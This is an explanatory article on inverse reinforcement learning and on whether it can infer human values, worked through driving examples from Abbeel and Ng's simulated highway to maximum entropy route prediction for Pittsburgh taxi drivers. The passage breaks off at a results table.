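# Inverse reinforcement learning for inferring human values, and why it is harder outside driving

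## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal that would explain observed behaviour. The input is a record of what a person or other agent did. The output is a reward function, which gives each situation or act a number, chosen so that someone trying to collect a high total would have behaved roughly as the record shows. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the task as "the problem of extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". They meant it for acquiring a skill from an expert and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

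Researchers have tried the method most on driving, which suits the first use well because people can drive competently but describe the skill badly. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a highway driver trades off: following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that although they could drive, they could not confidently say how much weight each item should get. But demonstrations are easy to collect. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that car makers can learn from their own customers' driving.

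The second use has attracted people who worry about advanced AI. If a reward function can explain how a person drives, perhaps a richer one could explain the rest of what the person does, and an AI system could learn human values by watching. Critics dispute this, and much of the disagreement is about what the method infers.

### The decision problem

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a driver on an entry ramp who has to join a congested freeway. IRL usually starts by describing such a scene as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision problem. Each state is a snapshot of the positions and speeds of the driver's car and the cars nearby. The actions are what the driver can do next, such as accelerate, brake or hold speed. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state,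 since the car behind may or may not slow down to make room. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and the action, so if it matters that another driver flashed her lights a moment ago, the state has to include the flash.

The remaining two parts are the reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a reward ten seconds away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

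A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A crude example is "pull out whenever the gap exceeds 30 metres". Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted total reward. IRL starts from trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a demonstrator produced, and searches for the reward function. In the classical version, Arora and Doshi explain, the learner already knows the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, and observes the trajectories perfectly. Only the reward is unknown, so a mistake about anything else can distort the inferred reward.

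It is hard to write a reward by hand that covers every aspect of a good merge. Arora and Doshi give +1 to an action that brings the merging car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 to an action that does the opposite. This captures one aspect but leaves out keeping a safe distance behind one car and not cutting in too close ahead of another. Each of these needs its own term and numerical value, which someone has to tune against the others.

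IRL takes over the tuning. Researchers first choose features, meaning measurable properties of a situation such as the seconds saved or the distance to the nearest car. They then usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here φ is the list of feature values in a given situation and w is the list of weights. Researchers choose the features, and the algorithm infers the weights. If the driver cares about something missing from the list, the algorithm can't give it a weight, and its influence either distorts the weight of a related feature or looks like noise. Some newer methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but the linear form is still commonly used. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adopts it as standard and assumes, as most papers do, that the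 features are known.

### Copying the driver, or inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to learn from the same recordings. It trains a model to predict the driver's action directly from the state, without first inferring a reward function. It can do well as long as new situations resemble the recorded ones.

Suppose the recordings come from dry days, on which the driver pulled out at gaps of 30 metres or more. In rain, cars take longer to brake, so the same gap leads to a closer pass. The clone still pulls out at 30 metres, because it has learned only the link between that gap and pulling out. A system with a reward function can keep the same weights on time and closeness, swap in the transition probabilities for a wet road, and recompute which action has the highest expected total reward. It may well wait for a bigger gap, as a sensible driver would, even though its preferences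 haven't changed.

Abbeel and Ng called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase later writers often repeat. They said the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes this claim, which is more an argument about structure than an experimental finding. Arora and Doshi explain that a slight change in how noisy the environment is can make a learned policy useless, because there is no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward function remains valid. If the new environment contains extra states, the reward function may only need to be extended to cover them.

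The case against copying behaviour is fairly solid. In a worked comparison, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that a cloned policy moved into a new environment can produce meaningless behaviour, whether or not the starting point has changed. The case for inferring rewards instead is weaker. Villin and colleagues write only that a reward can "in principle" transfer, since many rewards fit the same behaviour and demonstrations in a single environment are not enough to identify the right one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how researchers model travel decisions, notes that a reward that reproduces today's traffic on a road network may not credibly forecast what drivers will do after a new toll or a road closure.

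So transfer depends on whether the inferred reward captures something that stays the same when circumstances change. If the ramp driver pulled out early because someone behind was honking, and the analyst had no feature for honking, the analyst will overestimate how much weight the driver puts on saving time. The forecast for an empty ramp in the rain will then be wrong too.

### From choices to weights

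An analyst also needs a behavioural model to infer weights from actions. This model is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. Ng and Russell's definition assumes optimal behaviour. Actual drivers accept a given kind of gap on some days and reject it on others, which strict optimality allows only if the options are exactly tied.

The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common language for many kinds of human feedback. For a person choosing option c from a set of options, it gives the probability

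P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option, the sum runs over every option c′ in the set, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 all options are equally likely. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. In between, better options are exponentially more likely without being certain, so expensive mistakes are rare and cheap ones common.

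With two options the formula becomes very simple. Divide one probability by the other and the denominators cancel; take the logarithm and what remains is

log-odds = β × (difference in reward)

Inference is possible because how often a person picks one option over another shows which one they prefer and how strongly.

A driver facing a single gap has two obvious options, to take it or wait. For a whole drive, Jeon and colleagues treat the demonstration as an implicit choice among all the trajectories the driver could have taken. In a variant, the driver chooses action by action, and each action's score is the long-run reward that follows from it, not just the immediate reward. They warn that the analyst may get the implicit set of options wrong, because nobody observes it. For example, if a driver didn't notice a gap in the mirror, the formula still treats that gap as an option the driver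 rejected.

The Boltzmann rule predates IRL, and economists know it as the logit model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which still relies on the rule, credits it to Luce's 1959 work and later IRL research. Jeon and colleagues justify its form by showing that, if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, the rule assumes the least about which choices they make. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. The rule treats errors as random noise around the best option, but people also err systematically.

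Here is the whole inference on a small scale. Set β to 1 and let waiting have a reward of zero. The ramp driver meets two kinds of gap many times:

| Gap | Time saved | Closer pass | How often taken | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter saving | 10 seconds | 5 metres | 73% | about 1 |
| Longer saving | 20 seconds | 5 metres | 95% | about 3 |

The log-odds come from ln(0.73/0.27) and ln(0.95/0.05). With two features, the reward for taking a gap is the weight on time multiplied by the seconds saved, minus the weight on closeness multiplied by the metres lost. That gives two equations:

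10·w(time) − 5·w(closeness) = 1

20·w(time) − 5·w(closeness) = 3

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 10·w(time) = 2, so each second saved raises the reward by 0.2. Putting that back into the first equation gives 2 − 5·w(closeness) = 1, so each metre closer lowers the reward by 0.2. This driver gives up one metre of clearance to save one second. The weights can also be used to predict the driver's response to a gap that nobody has observed. A gap that saves 10 seconds and passes 10 metres closer has a reward of zero, so the driver should take it half the time.

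Transport researchers have long inferred what people value from their choices. In the logit models that Tran and colleagues review, utility is a weighted sum of attributes such as travel time and cost, and the weights can yield a "value of time". Tran and colleagues say the analyst must have the right set of alternatives, utility function and scale for this to work.

The last two conditions matter even for the ramp. The choice of β = 1 was a convention. If the analyst had set β to 2, each weight would have been 0.1, because only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, but the exchange rate would still have been one second for one metre. That rate depends on the analyst's assumption that the driver's reluctance to pull out is due entirely to distance. Both gaps pass 5 metres closer, so the percentages show only that something about pulling out lowers this driver's reward by one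 unit. A driver who dislikes pulling out but is indifferent to clearance would produce the same two percentages, and would take the unobserved gap 73% of the time instead of half. A third gap with a different clearance would distinguish the two explanations, if the driver ever meets one.

### Three things called "values"

We might naturally say that this driver values a second as much as a metre. Abbeel and Ng suggested in a footnote that the "true" reward in driving is perhaps "our personal happiness", which nobody knows how to write as a function of where the cars are. These meanings of "values" are easy to confuse, and at least three need to be distinguished.

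"Values" can mean three things. The first is the reward that explains a person's behaviour. The rate at which a driver trades metres of room for seconds is a value only in this sense. The second is what the person would prefer on reflection. The same driver, shown the stopping distances at freeway speed, might wish to leave twice the room. The third is moral values, which concern what the driver ought to do. The person in the neighbouring car bears part of the risk and gets none of the ten seconds the driver saves. Whether the driver may impose that risk is a separate question from how the driver trades metres for seconds, or would trade them on reflection.

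Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes these distinctions within a longer list of things an AI system might align with, and explains why one cannot simply be inferred from another. What people choose can differ from what they would want if informed, because they choose in ignorance, out of addiction, or with too much weight on the present. Their preferences also adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may come to ask for little. An analyst who wants the informed preference therefore has to correct the observed choices, and Gabriel notes that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. The correction also doesn't ensure that the resulting preferences are moral. On Hume's view, full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including a cruel one.

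He objects to inferring morality directly from behaviour because of the old distinction between facts and values. Studying what people do, or what they already believe, cannot settle what they ought to do, because they might be mistaken. He therefore concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices".

The word "just" matters there, because the argument shows that behaviour is not enough but leaves open that it is evidence. Gabriel grants that there may be good reasons to train AI systems to understand human values and intuitions from the bottom up. He also thinks that in practice a system would have to align with people's beliefs about value, and data can provide evidence of those beliefs. A defender of IRL can accept all of his distinctions, leave the moral question to some other procedure, and still hold that a reward inferred with a good enough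 account of human error would come close to what people want on reflection.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that even this much will work. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a number recording the result leaves the reasons out. For example, two ramp drivers might have the same weight of 0.2 per metre of clearance, one because he fears for his paintwork and the other because she does not want to frighten anyone. Their driving records would match on an ordinary freeway. Among empty driverless vans, however, the second driver may stop caring about clearance, a change that no weight on metres would have predicted.

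The dispute about IRL and human values is over the step from the reward that explains people's behaviour to what they want on reflection, and to what is right. Much of the work on driving doesn't need this step. A car predicting whether the driver alongside will yield can use whichever reward predicts best, whether or not that driver would endorse its weights. The step matters when a machine has to act on someone's behalf, or weigh ten seconds of one person's time against another person's safety.

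## 1998–2004: the first algorithms and a simulated highway

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) asked which reward function an agent is optimising, given records of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical world, including the agent's body. Two years later, Ng and Russell formulated the question algebraically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their simplest case has a finite number of states, a reward that depends only on the state, and an analyst who already knows the demonstrator's whole policy.

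### When a policy is optimal

Call the action that the demonstrator takes in each state a₁, whatever it happens to be there. Let V(s) be the discounted total that the demonstrator can expect from state s onwards. Now imagine a single departure: in state s the demonstrator takes some other action a, then goes back to the usual policy. The reward for being in s is the same either way, so it cancels, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows in a few lines. Only the next states differ. The policy is optimal exactly when no such departure pays in any state:

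P_a₁V ≥ P_aV for every other action a

P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, with one row per state. V also depends on the reward, because it adds up what the policy collects now, one step on, two steps on and so forth:

V = R + γP_a₁R + γ²P_a₁²R + … = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

Here γ is the discount factor and I the identity matrix. Substituting this into the first line gives Ng and Russell's condition:

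(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Read from right to left, the expression adds up the rewards along the demonstrator's policy, then compares the total from where a₁ leads with the total from where a leads. The total for a₁ must never be lower.

A highway with two states shows how weak this condition is. The car is either in a clear lane or behind a truck, and each of two actions always leads to one of those states. The driver always picks the clear lane. With γ = 0.9, being in the clear lane and staying there is worth 10·R(clear). Being behind the truck and then moving over is worth R(truck) + 9·R(clear). The condition requires the first value to be at least as large as the second, which simplifies to R(clear) ≥ R(truck). Rewards of 1 for the clear lane and 0 for the truck satisfy it, as do 0 and −100, or 5 and 4.99.

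Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition. If R = 0 everywhere, the left side is zero whatever the matrices contain, so the inequality holds for every policy in every environment, and no way of driving is worse than another. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate and of no practical use. Excluding it doesn't help much. They show that if any reward makes the observed policy strictly better than its rivals, infinitely many do, even when rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one.

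Ng and Russell therefore had to choose among rewards, and they preferred those under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, summed over all states. From that sum they subtracted a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours solutions with few non-zero rewards. They also capped how large any single reward could be. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard linear-programming software solves the problem quickly.

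On the two-state highway, with a cap of 1 and any λ below 2, the program returns R(clear) = 1 and R(truck) = −1. With λ above 2, it returns the zero reward again. The driver's behaviour determines only which reward is larger, while the exact values depend on the cap and penalty the analyst chose. Ng and Russell acknowledged this, describing their criteria as natural heuristics.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what an animal or a person is optimising, but it mattered less to Abbeel and Ng, who in 2004 only wanted a machine to drive as well as the demonstrator.

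### Matching what the driver accumulates

Abbeel and Ng started from the weighted-sum reward, R = w·φ, and asked what a whole drive is worth under it. Because the reward is linear, the weights come out of the sum:

expected total reward of policy π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

They called μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. It is a list giving the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. If a feature is 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, its entry is the expected discounted time in that lane. An analyst can estimate the demonstrator's list, μ_E, by averaging over recorded drives, without knowing any weights.

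Two shoppers with the same goods in their baskets pay the same bill, whatever the prices. In the same way, a policy with the demonstrator's feature expectations earns the demonstrator's total reward, whatever the true weights w* are. If the lists match only approximately, to within a distance ε, the loss is small too:

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The second uses Abbeel and Ng's convention of scaling the true weights, w*, so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps the length of w* at or below 1.

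What remains is to find a policy whose list is close to μ_E. The algorithm does so in a loop:

1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights.
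5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse step, a guess at what the demonstrator might be trying to achieve, given that none of the policies so far does as well. Geometrically, it is the problem a support vector machine solves, separating one point from a set of others with the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version that replaces the optimisation with a projection onto a line, and it converged slightly faster in their tests.

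A simple example is an empty road with three lanes and a verge on each side, where the only features are the shares of time spent in each of the five places. The demonstrator spends 60% of the time in the right lane and 40% in the middle, while the random policy spends 20% in each place. The first weights are the demonstrator's shares minus the random policy's: +0.4 for the right lane, +0.2 for the middle and −0.2 for each of the rest. The best policy for those weights always stays in the right lane, which overshoots the demonstrator's 60%. The next weights, up to scale, are 0 for the right lane, +0.3 for the middle and −0.1 for each of the others, and the best policy for them always stays in the middle lane. The loop can then stop, because a mixture of 60% the right-lane policy and 40% the middle-lane policy has exactly the demonstrator's feature expectations.

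The last set of weights in this example ranks the middle lane above the right one, although the demonstrator spent more time on the right. The algorithm used those weights to find the next policy. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly" and that its guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations. Rawat and Rust (2026) likewise explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey comparing IRL with econometrics, that matching is enough for imitation but does not determine a unique set of weights.

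Abbeel and Ng's mixed policy also drives differently from the human demonstrator. It selects one policy at random at the start of each drive and follows it to the end. It would spend six drives in ten entirely in the right lane and the other four entirely in the middle, while the demonstrator moved between the two. The five features don't capture this difference, so if it matters to the demonstrator, the analyst needs to add a feature for lane changes.

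When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection performs within ε of the demonstrator under the true weights. Those weights are unknown, so the designer can't compute which policy it is. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer who doesn't want to use the mixture inspect the candidates and pick an acceptable one. They show that with k features, the designer needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies.

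Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The demonstrator could be suboptimal, since the algorithm only had to match the demonstrator's performance. But the margin in step 2 treats the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives under a single reward. Rawat and Rust attribute the later move to probabilistic methods, such as maximum entropy IRL, to the objection that real demonstrations are noisy and that the features always miss something the expert cared about.

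### Five ways to drive on a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng wrote a small simulator for the driving experiment. The car travels on a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Its five actions are steering into one of the three lanes and driving off the road, parallel to it, on the left or the right. Because the car cannot brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision.

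Fifteen features describe each moment. Five record which of the three lanes or two verges the car is on. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, from seven car lengths on one side to two on the other. A distance of zero means a collision.

One of the two authors then drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Sampling ten times a second gave one trajectory of 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all, then preferred the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane and the verge, in that order. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver stayed in the right lane but swerved off the road to avoid other cars. The "right lane nasty" driver drove on the right verge and came back onto the road to hit cars. The "middle lane" driver stayed in the middle lane regardless of traffic and crashed into every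 car in the way.

Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each driving style and chose the final policy by inspection. This table gives the share of time that the demonstrator and the chosen policy each spent in collision, and the weights that produced that policy. Their paper printed six of the fifteen features.

| Style | Collisions, driver | Collisions, learned | Weight: collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
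|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 | −0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

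Abbeel and Ng report that the method could qualitatively mimic every style, and the collision columns support this. As they say, the weights "generally make intuitive sense", though their theory guarantees nothing about them. The last two rows are the most impressive, because both drivers spent 6% of the time in collision, one on purpose and the other through indifference, and the weights reflect the difference. Collision has the largest weight in the first driver's row, while in the second's its weight is tiny compared with the weight on the middle lane.

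Other weights are less convincing as descriptions of what the driver wanted. The nice driver meant to prefer the middle lane to the left, but the weights for those two lanes are equal to three decimal places. The nasty driver had no instructions about lanes, but each lane still received a positive weight because the cars to hit were in the lanes.

Even the signs of the lane weights are partly arbitrary. The car is always in exactly one of the five places, so adding the same number to all five weights changes every total equally and affects no decision. Subtracting 0.05 from each of the five weights in the first row would make the nice driver appear to dislike every lane, the right one least, without changing the driving. Theorems from the 2020s establish how much ambiguity of this kind remains in general.

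The experiment is weak evidence. The experimenters supplied the demonstrations, chose among the candidate policies and judged how well the result matched the demonstrations. Each candidate came with its own weights, so their choice also determined which weights appear in the table. The styles existed only as instructions to a driver, so there was no true reward to score the result against. The experiment does show that two minutes of driving were enough to produce five recognisably different driving styles.

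### An apprentice as bad as its teacher

Two of those five drivers tried to hit other cars, and the method imitated them as faithfully as it did the careful ones. The proof measures performance by the demonstrator's own reward, so if the demonstrator wants crashes, a policy that crashes as often counts as a success. Anyone who hopes to learn human values this way has to decide whose behaviour to record without help from the algorithm.

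Three years later, Syed and Schapire raised a closely related complaint in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. Under the 2004 guarantee, they wrote, the apprentice does "almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly". They recast the problem as a game in which one player picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make that policy look as bad as possible relative to the demonstrator. The best policy in this game does at least as well as the demonstrator under every set of weights the opponent may choose, and sometimes does better under all of them.

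Doing better than the demonstrator requires extra information. Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, and can therefore define the features so that more of any of them is never bad. In their own driving simulator, which had three possible speeds, they treated speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. They then demonstrated bad driving at the slowest speed, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced both rates exactly. Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic algorithm drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road.

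But the algorithm drove the same way, on all three measures, when it had no demonstrator at all. The improvement came from the designers' view of what is good, with no visible contribution from the demonstration. When a designer doesn't know a feature's sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative and letting the data decide. If the designer does this for every feature, the advantage disappears and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the demonstrator. The sign is obvious for collisions but much less so for telling a friend an unwelcome truth, where a designer using this method would have to settle part of the moral question before any learning began.

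### How many demonstrations are enough

The feature expectations come from a finite number of drives, so they contain sampling error. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the apprentice comes within ε of the demonstrator if the number of recorded trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features and the logarithm is natural. Since they bound the reward at each step by 1, no policy can collect more than 1/(1−γ) in total. The product ε(1−γ) is therefore the permitted loss as a fraction of that maximum. Suppose we accept a loss of one tenth, so that ε(1−γ) = 0.1, and a 5% chance of failure, so that δ = 0.05.

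With 10 features, the first factor is 20/0.01 = 2,000 and the second is log(400), or about 6, so the product is about 12,000 trajectories. With 1,000 features, the factors are 200,000 and about 10.6, and the product is about 2.1 million. If each trajectory were a two-minute drive, 12,000 would take 400 hours and 2.1 million would take about eight years of nonstop driving.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. They come from an inequality that holds for any distribution of the feature values, and they also assume that the errors in all the features add up in the worst possible way. In practice, far fewer drives were enough. The same settings would require about 19,000 drives for the highway's 15 features, but Abbeel and Ng used one.

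Abbeel and Ng also tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features, where each move failed 30% of the time. Because they had set the true reward themselves, they could measure performance against it. The apprentice needed only a few demonstrations to perform nearly as well as the expert, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions did.

Syed and Schapire later removed most of the dependence on the number of features, k. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the loss from sampling error can't exceed the largest error in any single feature, so errors don't accumulate across features. Their bound has a less favourable constant, but for the same loss and chance of failure, and with no other source of error, it requires about 10,800 trajectories for 10 features and 19,000 for 1,000. They believe the same analysis covers the 2004 algorithm. Using many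 features therefore need not require an impractical number of demonstrations, provided somebody can list the features.

### When the reward lies outside the features

Abbeel and Ng allow for an incomplete list of features. They show that if the true reward is w*·φ(s) plus a remainder that no choice of weights can reproduce, the apprentice's extra loss is at most proportional to the largest value of this remainder in any state. Syed and Schapire derive a similar bound for their algorithm, with an extra term of 2ε_R/(1−γ), where ε_R is the largest remainder under the best available weights. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because the error can recur at every step, and the 2 because the error can overstate the apprentice's reward while understating the demonstrator's.

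The possible loss is 2ε_R as a fraction of the maximum total reward. The apprentice may lose an extra 2% if the features miss at most 0.01 per step, but an extra 60% if they miss up to 0.3, in which case the guarantee is of little use.

Abbeel and Ng describe this as a graceful degradation, which is accurate when the missing part is small. They list not changing lanes too often among the things drivers trade off, but their simulated highway has no feature for lane changes. It is tolerable if the apprentice changes lanes a little more often than its teacher. Omitting a feature for pedestrians on the verge would be more serious, because the simulated car leaves the road to avoid collisions. The bound also depends on the worst state, however rare, so one serious omission is enough to make it uninformative.

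Abbeel and Ng point out that a rich enough set of features removes the problem. If the analyst gives every combination of state and action its own feature, a weighted sum can express any reward. But each weight would then apply to only one situation, and the analyst could learn nothing from a demonstration in one situation about any other. To generalise, an analyst needs a short list of features that includes everything important. Abbeel and Ng were able to write a usable list of fifteen features for highway driving.

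## 2007–2015: learning routes and driving styles from real drivers

On Abbeel and Ng's simulated highway, one person deliberately drove in each style for two minutes. Everyday driving is much less consistent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite earlier research on 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers, in which only 35% of the routes were the "fastest" according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in their city, in six situations such as rush hour and just after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation, and 15 of the students changed their choice with the situation. Four commercial mapping services gave three different routes for the same trip.

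The IRL methods of the time coped badly with drivers who took different routes between the same two places. Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006, looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a clear margin. If a driver takes the tunnel on Monday and the bridge on Tuesday, no such weights exist, because each route would have to beat the other. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that this is common. Drivers sometimes make mistakes, and sometimes respond sensibly to something the planner's model leaves out, such as a traffic report on the radio.

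Abbeel and Ng's feature matching can represent the alternating driver with a mixture of policies, but many mixtures match the same features, and the method has no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles for 136 miles. A mixture can also assign zero probability to a route the driver took.

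### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues kept the matching constraint and added the principle of maximum entropy, from Jaynes's work in the 1950s, to choose among the distributions that satisfy it. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so the distribution with the highest entropy favours no route more than the constraint requires. The circling driver's month has very low entropy because it puts all the interstate driving into one strange trip.

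Write τ for a trajectory, f(τ) for the list of feature totals along it, and f̄ for the average of those totals over the demonstrations. The problem is to choose a probability P(τ) for every trajectory so as to

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier. Let w be the list of multipliers for the matching constraint, one per feature, and κ the multiplier for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

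−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + κ = 0

Rearranging, and choosing κ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ′))

The sum in Z is over every possible trajectory τ′. The multipliers were introduced only to enforce the match, but they appear in the formula where reward weights would, and Gleave and Toyer interpret them that way. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with whole trajectories as the options. It has no separate rationality parameter β because the size of w includes it, so larger weights describe a more consistent driver.

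Finding w takes one more step. A good w makes the recorded trajectories probable, so the loss to minimise is the average of −log P(τ) over the demonstrations, which equals log Z(w) − w·f̄. The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of f(τ) under the model, so

gradient of the loss = E_w[f(τ)] − f̄

The gradient of the loss is the expected features minus the observed ones. If the current model predicts more interstate miles than the drivers drove, the algorithm lowers the weight on interstates. It stops when the expected and observed features match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then implies that the model gets as much reward as the demonstrator. When each action has only one possible outcome, the loss is also convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a poor local solution.

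Suppose three routes take 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and a driver's trips average 11 minutes. The driver could match that average by splitting trips evenly between the first two routes, or by taking the shortest route three times in four and the longest otherwise. Maximum entropy instead spreads the trips over all three routes, at about 62%, 27% and 12% (rounded). The algorithm can find these percentages by starting with a weight of zero on time, which makes all three routes equally likely and the expected time 12 minutes. The gradient is 12 − 11 = 1, so each minute must lower the reward. The expected time reaches 11 minutes when that reduction is about 0.42 per minute.

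The maximum entropy model applies the Boltzmann rule to whole trajectories, which affects the probability it gives each route. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, applied the rule at each intersection, scoring every turn by the best route that follows it. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two on a small map with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and fork later. The turn-by-turn rule gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. On the return trip the routes fork at a different point, so the probabilities change, although the roads and their rewards are the same. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

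The derivation above assumes that a turn always leads to the road the driver aimed for. On the freeway ramp, the car behind may or may not slow down, so the outcome depends partly on chance, and the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the traffic. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising this entropy would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Ziebart later replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the driver's own choices, given what the driver knows at each moment. The two versions give the same result when outcomes are certain, as they are in most work on routes.

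### The cost of the expectation

The observed features f̄ are easy to compute, but E_w[f(τ)] is an average over every route the driver could have taken. A trip through 30 intersections with three exits each has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible sequences of turns, which is too many to list.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every route by working through the road network one segment at a time. They give the destination a value of 1. For every other segment, they multiply the exponential of each available turn's reward by the value of the segment it leads to, then add the results to get the segment's value. The probability that the driver takes a turn is that turn's share of the sum. Starting from the origin, they then use these probabilities to calculate the expected number of times the driver uses each segment. Multiplying these counts by the segments' features and adding the results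 gives the expected feature totals.

This computation takes polynomial rather than exponential time. But the algorithm must repeat it after every change to the weights, and separately for every destination, because a road that leads towards the airport may lead away from the stadium. In their taxi experiment, Ziebart and colleagues reduced the computation further by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

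### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The researchers recruited 25 Yellow Cab drivers, with between one month and 40 years of experience, and logged their positions by GPS for 12 weeks. The data covered over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving. Software fitted the scattered GPS points to a map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stood still for long enough. It was hard to tell where a trip ended, because a quick stop to let a passenger out looks much like a long red light. About 30% of the trips were too short, too noisy or too full of loops to use.

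The states were the map's road segments, of which there were over 300,000, and the actions were the 900,000 transitions between them. Twenty-two features recorded a route's miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns by kind, from straight on to hard left. The same set of weights applied to all drivers and destinations.

Ziebart and colleagues trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips. They then gave it the start and end of each of the other 7,403 and compared its predicted route with the driver's:

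| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
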